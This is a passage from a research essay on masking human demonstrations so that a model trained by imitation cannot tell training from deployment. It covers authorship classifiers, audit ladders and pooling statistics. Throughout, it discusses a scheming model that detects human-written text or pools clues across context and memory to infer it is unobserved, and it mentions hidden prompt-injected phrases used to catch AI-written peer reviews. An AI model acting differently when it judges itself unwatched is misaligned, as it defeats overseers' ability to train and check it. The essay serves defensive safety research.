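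Allie's predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.697. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where a person had resigned, and in 0.1% of those where the person had played on. Zhang and colleagues also let it look further ahead in positions where it expected a person to think longer. In online games, this version's playing strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 rating points, compared with 127 for the version that didn't look ahead. The whole trial covered 7,483 games against 2,412 people.

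Some opponents complained that Allie took too long when there was only one reasonable move. They knew they were playing a program, so this wasn't a Turing test, in which judges have to work out who is human. But the complaint is about a weakness in Allie's design, because it predicts a time from the position before it has chosen a move.

In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) predicted a separate range of times for every possible move. Their average error was 2.33 seconds when the program was given the person's move and 3.75 seconds when it used no information about moves. People recapture a piece at once but hesitate before a risky sacrifice, so random delays would disguise a program's pace about as badly as random errors disguise its strength.

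Dziwniel and Lu also looked at what happens when people run short of time. Earlier programs in the Maia series receive no information about the clock, and Allie receives only the players' starting time. Dziwniel and Lu trained two nearly identical programs and gave only one of them the remaining time and the pace of recent moves. The table gives results for positions where the player had less than 5% of the starting time left.

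| | People | Program that sees the clock | Program that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average thinking time | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 3.1 s |
| Moves that were blunders | 11.6% | 11.4% | 9.5% |

The program without a clock blundered less often and moved more slowly than a human would. Its low blunder rate is a weak clue by itself, since a classifier given only whether a single move was a blunder could be right at most 51% of the time. Its slowness is easier to spot, and Dziwniel and Lu call it "a conspicuous tell of non-human play", though they haven't yet tested this with human judges. *Otter* (2026) describes another recent program that uses the clock and the last 20 moves.

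In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) recorded people and AI agents making their way to a target in a video game, then asked judges which of two videos looked more human. Agents that reliably reached the target didn't necessarily look human. People had to end each recording by hand, so their characters stood still for a moment at the end. The researchers masked this by cutting the last one to three seconds from the human videos, and they also covered a label showing the computer's name.

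The researchers then trained classifiers to replace the judges. The classifiers distinguished people from agents well but couldn't reproduce the judges' finer rankings of how human the agents looked. The judges and classifiers evidently relied on partly different cues. A model trained on the demonstrations might rely on still other cues, so fooling people would be poor evidence that masking has worked.

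Pace matters most where demonstrations are recordings of someone using a computer, as in the office tasks that Wang, Shao and colleagues studied. Ordinary written answers don't include times. Developers can delete the times from a recording, but the number and order of the steps would still differ.

### When the demonstrator knows more than the model

The clock experiment also shows what a model learns when its demonstrators have information that it lacks. The people could see how much time they had left, but one of the programs was not given this information. It learned an average of relaxed and hurried play. It played slightly worse than people when there was plenty of time, but its moves were an average of 14.9 centipawns better than theirs when time had nearly run out.

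In language, missing information can turn into false statements. Suppose that riders send the mechanic photographs of a ruler held against their chain, but the developers save only the text. The mechanic's answers begin "Yours is at 12 1/16" half the time, and give 12 or 12 1/8 inches in a quarter of cases each. The model can't see the photographs. It minimises the training loss by giving the three measurements probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, so it will always state a measurement, and the chance that it is right is

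0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 37.5%

The other 62.5% of its answers will be wrong and just as confident. The model won't learn to express uncertainty, because the mechanic never needed to. A classifier that sees only the text won't detect the problem, since each measurement appears exactly as often in the model's output as in the mechanic's.

The same gap can reveal authorship to a model that has more information about the case than the classifier does. If an answer contains a correct measurement that nothing in the conversation supports, whoever wrote it had another source of information. The model could infer that it didn't write the answer and is therefore probably in training.

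A model that didn't know the mechanic's wear limits could learn them from the demonstrations, because they are the same for every rider. It has much less chance of learning a fact that comes up only once. From many such facts, it may mainly learn the habit of giving precise figures, and then apply that habit to questions where it doesn't know the figures.

### What it costs to close the gap

Demonstrators could hold back knowledge the model lacks. The mechanic would leave out the sixteenths of an inch, but then the model would never learn them, and such expertise is a large part of the reason for hiring a mechanic. This is also hard to do convincingly, because the mechanic would have to copy the model's particular gaps in knowledge. The weakened versions of Stockfish show that lowering overall skill doesn't produce the right gaps.

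Chess programs avoid the need for this by taking skill as an input. Monroe and colleagues give Maia-3 both players' ratings, so it can learn from beginners and experts without mixing them up. Developers could similarly label demonstrations with the writer's expertise. They would have to use the same labels in the same proportions after training, or the labels would give the model a way to distinguish training from later use.

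Adding mistakes is worse, because the trained model would learn to make them. A system like Maia, trained on the model's own errors, could predict where a mistake would be believable, which avoids the problem with random mistakes but not this one. A wrong wear limit could leave a rider with a chain that slips in traffic, which is more serious than losing a game of chess. Few mistakes in practical advice would be harmless, as Greenblatt and Roger require.

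Giving the model the missing facts does the least damage to imitation. In Dziwniel and Lu's experiment, showing the program the clock raised its rate of matching human moves by 0.73 percentage points overall and by 2.45 points when time had nearly run out. The facts have to be accurate. A larger version was 4.9 points ahead of Maia-3 in severe time trouble, but lost 4.3 points of that lead when Dziwniel and Lu replaced its clock readings with those from other games. In the mechanic's case, developers would have to save the photographs and show them to the model. Some knowledge can't be passed on this way, such as what a worn gear sounds like to someone who has heard hundreds of them.

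The model also needs the same kind of information after training, and developers might be tempted to falsify it to get better output. When Dziwniel and Lu told their program that it had plenty of time in positions where the human player had almost none, its blunder rate fell from 11.4% to 9.0%. But the human games would rarely combine a full clock with a frantic finish, so a scheming model could take the combination as a sign that nobody was training it.

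Finally, developers can drop the tasks where the gap appears. Monroe and colleagues exclude the rest of a game once a player has less than 30 seconds left, because hurried moves are noisier. On the kind of positions they kept, Dziwniel and Lu's larger program matched human moves only 0.42 percentage points more often than Maia-3. Its lead was far bigger in time trouble, which suggests that the exclusion made Maia-3 worse at matching hurried moves, although the two programs also differed in other ways.

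Dropping tasks lowers accuracy by a few points and also undermines the safety argument, which needs the same mix of tasks in training and in use. Suppose that developers remove every question about hub gears because the answer "I've no idea" would reveal a human writer. When a rider later asks about hub gears, the model can detect from the question alone that its answer won't be used for training. To prevent this, the developers would have to keep such questions away from the model after training too, much as Christiano's game excludes tasks that only one of the players can do.

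## Auditing masked text with stronger and stronger classifiers

No program lists all the ways an ordinary answer might look human, so developers who want to know whether a mask works have to train classifiers on the masked text and measure how accurately they classify it. The most systematic experiments of this kind come from research on telling language models apart, where light disguises have worked poorly.

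### Eight models and a ladder of disguises

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, gave 799 prompts to eight models: Llama-4 Maverick, Qwen-3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma-4 31B, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini-2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. A simple classifier then had to name the model behind each answer. It used four groups of features, separately and together:

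- structure: 25 measures such as length, headings, lists, punctuation and repeated phrases
- grammar: variety of vocabulary, function words and sequences of parts of speech
- words: the frequency of words, word pairs and short runs of letters
- meaning: an embedding of the whole answer.

The researchers disguised the answers in stages. They first cut up to 15 words from each end, which removed stock openings and closing offers. Then they removed the formatting, and finally all capitals, punctuation and symbols. Separately, GPT-4o mini paraphrased each original answer in full, and the researchers cleaned the paraphrases in the same way. A classifier guessing at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

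| Version of the answers | Structure | Grammar | Words | Meaning | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.42% | 60.72% | 80.07% | 66.04% | 81.41% |
| Ends trimmed | 48.78% | 58.93% | 76.27% | 60.81% | 76.14% |
| Formatting also removed | 41.88% | 56.34% | 72.48% | 56.23% | 71.86% |
| Capitals and punctuation also removed | 25.59% | 49.62% | 67.76% | 50.94% | 67.04% |
| Fully paraphrased | 48.12% | 53.32% | 68.18% | 57.81% | 71.86% |
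| Fully paraphrased, then cleaned | 23.08% | 41.79% | 53.94% | 41.90% | 55.87% |

Even after the heaviest masking, the combined classifier was right more than four times as often as guessing. Word choice was the strongest single clue in every row. The embedding was supposed to capture meaning, but its accuracy fell by 15 points when masking removed only the ends, formatting, capitals and punctuation, so it must also have picked up a good deal of style.

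An accuracy among eight models isn't directly comparable with one for two sources, but it does imply a minimum distance between them. Let p₁ to p_K be the probabilities that K equally common sources give to a text. At each text, the largest of these is at most p₁ plus every positive difference pᵢ − p₁. Adding this up over all texts shows that a classifier with accuracy a requires

average d between pairs ≥ (Ka − 1) / (K − 1)

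With 55.87% accuracy across eight models, the average distance between pairs is at least 0.50. The best classifier for each pair would therefore be right at least 75% of the time on average.

Accuracy depended heavily on the task. In a test on new prompts, accuracy on the original answers was 95% for arguments and advice, 88% for creative writing and 85% for explanations, but only 36% for rewriting a passage and 39% for combining supplied notes. A task that fixes the content leaves fewer choices on which models can differ. Bicycle advice falls under arguments and advice, the easiest category to recognise.

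The classifier also did worse with less text. It was right 22–27% of the time when given 50 words of a paraphrased and cleaned answer, compared with about 50% when given the whole answer. This supports Greenblatt and Roger's preference for short chunks, though 50 words still contained some identifying information.

Their proposal also requires the model to be unable to distinguish its own text from its predecessor's. Modarres and colleagues came close to testing this. They fine-tuned two models on mathematics, then applied the learned change at seven strengths. A single feature group separated the changed models from the original with 58–60% accuracy for Llama and 68–70% for Qwen. Between neighbouring strengths, accuracy was only 51–53% for Llama and 55–57% for Qwen. Small updates between rounds of training therefore seem much safer than large ones.

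### Paraphrase, translation and summary

In an earlier study, *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a stronger classifier and found even more. They fine-tuned a language model to distinguish GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers and trained the classifier on the rewrites. The last column below applies the formula above to both studies.

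| Text | Accuracy | Guessing | Minimum average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: original | 97.1% | 20% | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 20% | 0.89 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 20% | 0.90 |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 20% | 0.48 |
| Modarres and colleagues: original | 81.41% | 12.5% | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased | 71.86% | 12.5% | 0.68 |
| Paraphrased and cleaned | 55.87% | 12.5% | 0.50 |

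Translation hid almost nothing, even though it replaces every word. Summaries hid far more because they dropped content, which makes them a poor choice for anyone who wants to imitate the writer.

The classifiers probably explain much of the gap between the studies. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on 10,000 answers per model, while Modarres and colleagues had about 640. On the same data, Sun and colleagues got 90.5% to 92.1% accuracy when they used four older language models as classifiers, and 97.1% with a newer one. An auditor with only the older classifiers would have reported about three times as many errors and thought the models that wrote the answers were more alike than they were.

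### Cleaning spelling and format

Cleaning is the simplest way to mask text, but it hides little. When Sun and colleagues removed punctuation, formatting and extra spaces, classifier accuracy fell only from 97.1% to 95.1%. Shuffling the remaining words lowered it to 88.9%. Formatting alone was a strong clue, since a classifier given only elements such as headings, lists and bold type was right 73.1% of the time. But the words carried much the same information, so removing the formatting made little difference.

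Neither study corrected spelling, but correcting it in human demonstrations is well worth doing because it removes a strong clue without reducing fidelity. Developers should run the same spelling tool on the model's text too, in case the tool introduces patterns of its own, such as American spellings.

Harsher cleaning soon damages the content. Removing punctuation, for example, turns the mechanic's "12 1/16" inches into "12 1 16", which no rider could use. Stripping text this far helps locate a signature, but developers couldn't train on the result.

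### Human writing that a model has revised

Both studies tested how well classifiers distinguish one model's text from another's. Neither included human writing, so their accuracies don't estimate how well a classifier would detect masked human demonstrations. Human writing might be easier to distinguish from a model's text than another model's text is, or it might be harder once the same program has rewritten everything.

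Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Imitate Before Detect*, had six models revise human-written news articles and tested whether a detector could tell the revisions from the originals. Fast-DetectGPT, a leading detector of the time, looks for text to which a language model assigns unusually high probability. Its AUROC was 0.97 on text that models had written themselves, but 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, on human articles that models had rewritten while keeping all the details.

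Rewriting does leave a trace, which the earlier testing missed. The researchers then trained the detector's language model on 500 pairs of human texts and versions polished by GPT-3.5, to prefer the polished ones. The training took less than four minutes. The AUROC on rewritten articles rose to 0.87, which requires a distance of about 0.5 or more.

Comparing people's text before and after rewriting shows that rewriting leaves a recognisable style. That matters for one-way matching, where the trained model's own answers would lack the style. The comparison doesn't show whether human origin is still detectable when the human text and the model's answers both go through the same rewriting model.

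The study of rewritten research ideas by Shahriar and colleagues is closer to that case and contains another reversal. After five rounds of shared rewriting, a classifier based on the language model T5 had an F1 score of 49.9% when the researchers trained it on fifth-round text alone. When they trained it on text from all five rounds, it scored 64.0% on the same kind of test. It presumably learned the clues from the earlier rounds, where they were still strong.

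### Why one beaten classifier proves little

A rewriting model trained against a classifier will learn to beat that classifier. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* that this success can be misleading. They trained a network to turn tweets into lists of numbers that predicted each tweet's mood. A second network, the adversary, was trained to recover from those numbers whether the tweet was in African-American English, their stand-in for the writer's race. The first network learned to make the adversary fail.

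By the end of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, so the information seemed to be gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the first network and trained a new classifier with the same design on the same data. It reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the earlier training. Without any attempt at removal, accuracy had been 64.5%. With a different main task, the new classifier reached 63.1%.

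One likely reason is that the adversary trained against a model that kept changing, while the new classifier could train on a fixed one for as long as it needed. Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because new classifiers also recovered the information from the original training data. The tweets they consistently classified correctly contained rarer words, which may have appeared too few times for the adversary to learn from them. A trained rewriting model could leave a mechanic's jargon in place for the same reason.

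Stronger adversaries helped only partly. The new classifier's accuracy fell to 54.8% with five adversaries at once, but with ten, the network could no longer learn its main task.

Later work has improved the removal methods and found new ways for a test to fail. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes one removal attempt after which neural networks did no better than chance at detecting the hidden trait, while a support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier, was right about 80% of the time. The researchers therefore tried ten classifiers in each test and reported the best score. By that measure, the strongest earlier methods still left the trait detectable at 8 to 14 points above chance. The researchers' own method brought the score close to chance, usually with some loss of accuracy on the main task,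 though the loss was small with a more capable language model.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) also reports near-random scores, achieved by keeping fewer of the numbers in each list. So removal may be possible, but someone has to decide what other information can be lost. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham write in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) that existing nonlinear methods still leave it unclear whether a trait has been removed or is only harder to find. They prove that their own method removes the trait completely under ideal conditions. One of those conditions is that the trait is independent of everything worth keeping, but human authorship is not independent of human knowledge.

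These experiments hide traits in a model's internal vectors, but research on hiding a text's author has run into the same problem with ordinary prose. In *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (2022), disguising the text lowered author-identification accuracy by up to 20–30%, but a classifier trained on disguised text came within 5% of the original accuracy.

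### An audit, from cheap tests to expensive ones

An audit should begin with pairs of episodes on the same tasks, one by a person and one by the trained model, each in the exact form the model would receive. If the person answers questions about chains while the model answers questions about brakes, a classifier can tell the episodes apart by topic alone. A separate run on the real training mix then shows whether the choice of tasks reveals the source.

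All versions of one answer, and all answers to one prompt, belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise a classifier can score well by memorizing particular texts. Holding out a whole collection of prompts also helps. When Modarres and colleagues did this, accuracy on the original answers fell from 81.41% to an average of 75.52%.

The classifier needs two test splits of the demonstrators' text. Testing on people who are absent from its training data shows whether there is a general human signature. Testing on new answers by people who are in its training data shows whether it can recognise individuals, an ability that would be just as useful to a scheming model whose demonstrations all come from the same 40 people. If the classifier scores high only on the second split, hiring more writers may help.

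Every classifier should train on masked text. *TAROT* (2024), another study of disguised authorship, used one classifier trained on an equal mixture of original and disguised texts and another trained only on disguised ones. T5's recovery after training on all five rounds is a good reason to try both. The tests can then run in this order:

1. **Surface features**, such as length, punctuation, spelling and stray codes from software. If these separate the sources, the mask has failed in a way that is usually easy to repair. If they don't, the developers know only that the simplest clues have gone.
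2. **Word statistics**, meaning the frequency of words, short phrases and parts of speech. A success here names the telltale words, so people can judge whether replacing them would change the advice. A failure says nothing about clues that depend on context, such as a doubt in an unusual place.
3. **Embeddings**, with several kinds of classifier on top. Success doesn't prove that the content differs, because embeddings also carry style, but a signal that survives a further paraphrase of both sides probably lies partly in the content. Failure may only mean that the embedding discarded the relevant detail.
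4. **A fine-tuned language model**, as strong and as different from the trained model as the developers can afford. If it succeeds where the first three failed, the sources differ in some way that nobody may be able to name. If it fails, the developers have reasonable evidence against clues that a model of that strength could learn from that much data.
5. **The trained model itself.** Developers can measure how surprising it finds each source, then ask it about authorship with a full explanation, time to reason and labelled examples, since models recognise more when they know what to look for. A scheming model could deliberately answer badly, so developers should also fine-tune a copy to name the source. They should delete the copy afterwards, because it has practised exactly the skill that masking is meant to deny.

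The third test can be improved by removing from each answer's embedding what the prompt dictates. Modarres and colleagues did this by subtracting the average embedding of all eight models' answers to the same prompt, which raised accuracy on rewriting tasks from 30% to 49%. A normal detector doesn't have such a set of answers. But the trained model can predict fairly well what it would have written, so an auditor can reasonably subtract the embedding of a fresh answer by that model.

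If a classifier at any stage finds a difference on properly separated test data, that batch still contains a detectable difference, even if the other classifiers found none. If the classifiers at all five stages fail, the audit shows only that these methods found no difference on these tasks, at this length, with this much training data. This result applies only to the current version of the trained model, since the next version may write differently and detect more.

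### How much uncertainty remains

Before developers trust a classifier's failure to tell the texts apart, they can check that it can detect a small difference. They might change "also" to "as well" in a tenth of the human episodes, which creates a distance of at most 0.1 and allows an accuracy of at most 55% from that change alone. A classifier that misses this planted habit would probably miss a natural one of the same size. Retraining the classifier on increasing amounts of data also helps. The classifier that Sun and colleagues used kept improving up to about 10,000 examples per model, so a score of 50% after 500 examples may only mean that the classifier needs more data.

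Chance adds its own margin. On 1,000 independent test episodes, half from each source, an observed accuracy of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 53%. Answers by the same person aren't independent, though. If 40 people each wrote 25 answers, and the classifier's errors on any one person's answers have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 human answers contain only as much information as

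1,000 / (1 + 24 × 0.1) ≈ 294

independent ones. Choosing the best of several classifiers biases the result the other way. The best of ten useless classifiers would typically score about 52% on 1,000 independent episodes, so developers should choose the winner on one set of data and report its score on another.

The hardest thing to rule out is a rare but very strong clue. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 of the model's episodes and confidently recognises none. At 95% confidence, the true share of recognisable episodes could still be as high as 0.3%. In Greenblatt and Roger's example with a billion questions, that would be about three million answers in which the model could tell that it was not in training. Lowering that limit to one in ten million would take 30 million episodes.

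The model can write that many episodes, but people can't easily do the same. If a blunder appears in 1% of the model's episodes and in none of 1,000 human ones, the human rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The developers would know only that the blunder is at least about three times as common in the model's episodes, though it could be three thousand times as common.

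## Peer reviews and the difference between judging one text and many

Two datasets can be easy to tell apart even when a classifier can't tell which one any single episode came from. Researchers who study AI use in scientific peer review rely on this to estimate how much of a conference's reviewing came from a language model, without deciding who wrote any particular review. An auditor of masked demonstrations can pool episodes in the same way, but a model working on one task usually can't.

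### Estimating a share without judging any review

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, studied reviews from four AI conferences that took place after the release of ChatGPT:

1. They collected about 40,000 older reviews from ICLR, a large machine learning conference, which people had written before ChatGPT existed.
2. They gave a language model the same kind of papers and reviewing instructions and had it write reviews too.
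3. For every adjective t, they counted the share of human sentences that contain it, p(t), and the share of the model's sentences that do, q(t).
4. They computed the probability P(x) that a person would produce sentence x by multiplying p(t) for each adjective in the sentence and 1 − p(t) for each adjective missing from it. Q(x) is the same calculation with the model's shares.

They then treated the new reviews as a mixture, in which a share α of the sentences comes from Q and the rest from P. The log-likelihood of n sentences is

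ℓ(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the α that makes this sum largest, which is the share that makes the observed sentences most probable.

An example with a single adjective shows why this works. Suppose "commendable" appears in 1% of human sentences and 10% of the model's, and 190 of 10,000 new sentences contain it. The best estimate of α, the share of sentences the model wrote, solves 0.01(1 − α) + 0.10α = 0.019, which gives about 10%, give or take three percentage points. But a sentence containing "commendable" has only a 53% chance of being the model's.

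To test the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human and model-written reviews, with the model-written share set at known values from 0 to 25%. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, and within 2.4 for the robotics conference CoRL. The best method that classified texts one by one was off by up to 6.2 points on ICLR and 11.2 on the other conferences. Counting the texts a classifier flags usually gives the wrong share because false positives and false negatives rarely cancel out. If the true share is 10%, a classifier that flags 5% of human texts and misses 10% of the model's will flag 13.5% of all texts.

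On the real reviews, the estimate for ICLR rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% after it. NeurIPS rose from 1.9% to 9.1% and CoRL from 2.4% to 6.5%. The estimate was 16.9% for EMNLP, a language-processing conference with no earlier reviews to compare. Reviews for the Nature group of journals showed no clear rise. The estimate barely changed when ChatGPT corrected only the typos and grammar of human reviews, but reviews it had expanded from a reviewer's outline were counted almost entirely as model text. So α measures how much of the wording came from a model, and the criticisms may still have been the reviewer's own.

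### Newer estimates, and how far they disagree

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) applied the same method to individual reviews, treating each review's sentences as a small dataset. In the most recent ICLR it covered, 26.65% of reviews had an estimated α above 15%. A long text already contains many sentences, so pooling can begin within a single episode.

The mixture method depends on having the right reference text for Q. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point out that two earlier mixture studies of the same computer science abstracts gave 35% and 18%, because they had prompted different models in different ways. Their own method needs no model-written reference. They project how often a word would have appeared if the trend from before ChatGPT had continued, and compare that with how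 often it does appear. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, against a projected 33%. Even if every abstract edited by a model contained the word, the share of edited abstracts would have to be at least

(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 25%

The estimate rises to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers with larger sets of words. The projection is the weak point, because people may have picked up some of these words from models.

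Developers auditing a mask have an easier job than either group because they know who wrote every episode and can collect more from the trained model at any time.

Counts based on single reviews disagree even more. For ICLR 2026, Abdulhai and colleagues cite over 21% from the commercial detector Pangram. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) ran two other detectors, both set to flag only one in 1,000 reviews from before 2023. They flagged 44.6% and 16.5% of reviews for ICLR 2026, and 62.7% and 16.8% for ICLR 2027. Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as AI text. When a model polished human reviews but kept every point, one detector flagged 39.5% of them and the other 7.7%.

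### How small differences add up

Suppose that "I can't tell", the mechanic's phrase about the clicking bicycle, occurs in 12% of human episodes and 10% of the model's, and that the two sources otherwise match. The distance d is 0.02, so nobody can judge a single episode with a balanced accuracy above 51%. Now suppose somebody receives a batch of independent episodes, all from one source, and counts the phrase:

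| Episodes in batch | Average count, human | Average count, model | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 51% |
| 100 | 12 | 10 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 120 | 100 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 600 | 500 | 99% |

With 1,000 episodes, chance typically moves each count by about 10, so a cut-off near 110 gives the right answer most of the time. With 5,000, the averages are 100 apart and chance moves each count by only about 20. The gap between the averages grows in proportion to the number of episodes n, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √n.

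This answers a well-known argument that detecting AI text is hopeless. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) showed that repeated paraphrasing could defeat the detectors of the time. With false alarms held at 1%, it cut detection of a watermark (a hidden pattern in a model's word choice) from 99.3% to 9.7%. They also proved the limit on AUROC used earlier to interpret the replaced-turn test. If d is below 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above about 0.7. A detector can catch 90% of AI text while flagging only 1% of human text only if d is at least 0.89. They expected better models to write more like people, which would shrink d and make detection less reliable.

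The limit is correct, but it applies to one text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* replies that investigators often have many, such as all the posts from one social media account. According to its rule, the number of independent texts needed for an AUROC of a grows in proportion to

(1/d²) × log(1/(1 − a))

so halving the distance quadruples the number of texts. For d = 0.02, 1/d² is 2,500, which falls between the last two rows of the table. Schnell sees no contradiction between the two papers, since one asks what happens when the sources move closer together and the other how much evidence can make up for it.

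The experimental support is less convincing than the mathematics. In one test, giving a detector two texts instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the detector's scores are roughly normally distributed, a second independent text should raise it to only about 0.81, so something else probably contributed.

The rule also needs two qualifications. First, 1/d² applies to common, weak clues, and rare, strong ones add up much faster. Suppose the model makes some blunder in 2% of its episodes and people never do. The distance is again 0.02, but a batch of 200 is enough for 99% accuracy, because a batch that size from the model almost always contains the blunder.

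A trial at the machine learning conference ICML shows that planted phrases can identify language model use in a single review, even when a detector's label is a weak guide. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that the organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed limited use. The detector Pangram classed 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, and 35.4% under the looser policy. With 500 reviews from each group, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But using the label to guess which policy applied to a single review would give the right answer only 56% of the time. The organisers also hid instructions in the papers they sent out under the ban, telling any language model to include two phrases drawn from a list of about 170,000. Only about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban contained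 both phrases, but a language model was almost certainly used for each of those. The organisers put the chance of even one false alarm among some 53,000 reviews at about one in 10,000.

The other qualification is that the texts must be independent. If 12% of people write "I can't tell" in every episode and the rest never do, 1,000 episodes by one person provide no more information about their use of this phrase than one does. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* extends its rule to dependent texts and finds that more of them are needed. Schnell goes further, warning that although extra text can't make the best classifier worse, it may not help.

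### What the auditor can see and the model can't

In Greenblatt and Roger's setting, where people do 1% of the tasks, the presence of "I can't tell" raises the probability that an episode belongs to training from 1% to 1.2%, and its absence lowers it to 0.98%. A scheming model could do almost nothing with so small a change, but an auditor with 5,000 episodes from each source would be almost sure to notice the difference.

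Training complicates the comparison because the model learns from the whole dataset. It can learn that people write the phrase slightly more often, much as Liang and colleagues learned p(t) and q(t) from old reviews, and it can use this to weigh the clue. But when the model judges a single episode, it has only that episode's evidence, so the limit of ½ + d/2 still applies. An auditor who wants to imitate the model should therefore train every classifier, including those in the previous section's ladder, on as many episodes as possible, and then have it judge full-length episodes one at a time.

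Some differences appear only when episodes are compared. Gusev took pairs of reviews of the same paper and measured what share of the problems in the shorter list also appeared in the other. At ICLR this overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Within a single paper, two reviews that the detector flagged overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two that it didn't. Wording explains little of this, since overlap rose by only 0.5 points when a model polished human reviews and by 0.9 when it rewrote them from an outline of their points.

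The same would probably happen with masked demonstrations. Forty mechanics might suggest a wide range of causes for a clicking noise, while 40 answers from the model mostly agree. Writing them all in a common style wouldn't remove that difference, and an auditor could find it by comparing answers to the same question. A model that sees only one answer can't make that comparison directly, but it can compare the answer with what it would have written itself.

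### When the model can pool too

A model has a batch of texts to judge whenever its context, the text it can read at once, holds many pieces from the same source, as in a conversation with hundreds of replies or a long programming task. Suppose the context contains 1,000 earlier answers, all written by people if the model is in training and all by the model itself if it is in use. If "I can't tell" appears in 100 of them, the probability that the model is in training falls from 1% to 0.14%. If it appears in 500 of 5,000, the probability falls to about one in two million, even though each answer could have passed an audit that checks one episode at a time.

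Memory has the same effect when it carries text from one task to the next. A running count of a few telltale phrases would be enough, even if the model didn't keep the answers themselves. Clearing the memory between tasks prevents this but sacrifices some usefulness. Developers could also make the memory uninformative by filling it with the model's own notes in both training and use. Greenblatt and Roger's chunks do something similar for a single answer.

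When a demonstrator is recognisable, the model can pool evidence from many of their texts during training. Suppose one mechanic writes 5,000 of the demonstrations. No single habit may stand out, but the model can learn which habits occur together and that this combination appears only in human text. A new answer in the same voice then indicates training, even though the context contains nothing else by that person. Clearing the memory doesn't help, because the knowledge is in the model's weights.

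Recognising only one of the 40 demonstrators would matter little. The model could identify some training episodes, where it would behave well anyway, but the probability that any other episode is training would barely change. If the model can recognise all 40, an unfamiliar style becomes good evidence that it is not in training. The previous section's test on new answers by known demonstrators checks whether the model can recognise them, without pooling.

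### Which standard to use, and what the stricter one costs

If a model handles one task at a time and keeps no memory, masking only has to work on single episodes. If the model can read k episodes from one source together, masking has to work on batches of k. Stricter masking takes more effort and makes the data less faithful to the original, just to hide differences the model could never use.

Masking gets much harder as k, the number of episodes judged together, grows. Suppose a model writes some phrase in 10% of its episodes, and developers will accept a best possible accuracy of 55% at telling human text from the model's. If they only have to mask single episodes, the human demonstrators can use the phrase in up to 20% of their episodes. For batches of 1,000, the limit drops to about 10.24%. Even with unlimited text from the model, checking this stricter limit for one phrase takes about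 60,000 human episodes, compared with a few dozen for the looser one.

A phrase is also the easy case, because the developers know what to count. To cover every possible clue, they can bound the distance for a batch of k independent episodes by kd, where d is the distance for a single episode. An accuracy of 55% corresponds to a distance of 0.1, so guaranteeing with this bound that accuracy stays at or below 55% for batches of 1,000 requires a d of at most 0.0001. The audits described so far cannot come close to confirming a distance that small.

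Judging texts in batches also reduces fidelity. Under the single-episode standard, the mechanics can keep every "I can't tell". To pass on batches of 5,000, a rewriting model would have to delete about one in six of these admissions or add false ones to the model's answers.

Good imitation training would narrow the gap without either step, by teaching the model to admit doubt as often as people do. Pooling many answers is the right way to check whether it has. If people write "I can't tell" in 12% of answers and the trained model does so in 10%, the model omits about 20 warnings per 1,000 answers, and nobody could discover this by reading the answers one at a time. Developers therefore have reason to require that the model match people across pooled answers, even where it is enough to mask style within single episodes.

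When a model can combine evidence from many texts, limiting how many it sees together will often be easier than perfecting the mask. Developers can shorten contexts or clear memories. They can also mix human and model text in the same proportions in training and in use. If earlier answers come from both sources at random, the model can't tell who is writing the current one by counting phrases in the earlier ones.

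## Whether the safety argument from imitation survives masking

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an AI that imitates people well enough would not take control of all humanity and let it die out, because no person has ever done so. Masking complicates this argument, because a model trained on masked data imitates people's work as rewritten by another model.

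### What the human record can show

Cohen and Hutter reason that no human has gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. An AI that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a human and easy to tell apart from one. Imitation training pushes a model towards being indistinguishable from people, so Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts this outcome should explain very carefully how training would fail. They contrast this with reinforcement learning over long periods, which pushes an AI to be as competent as possible.

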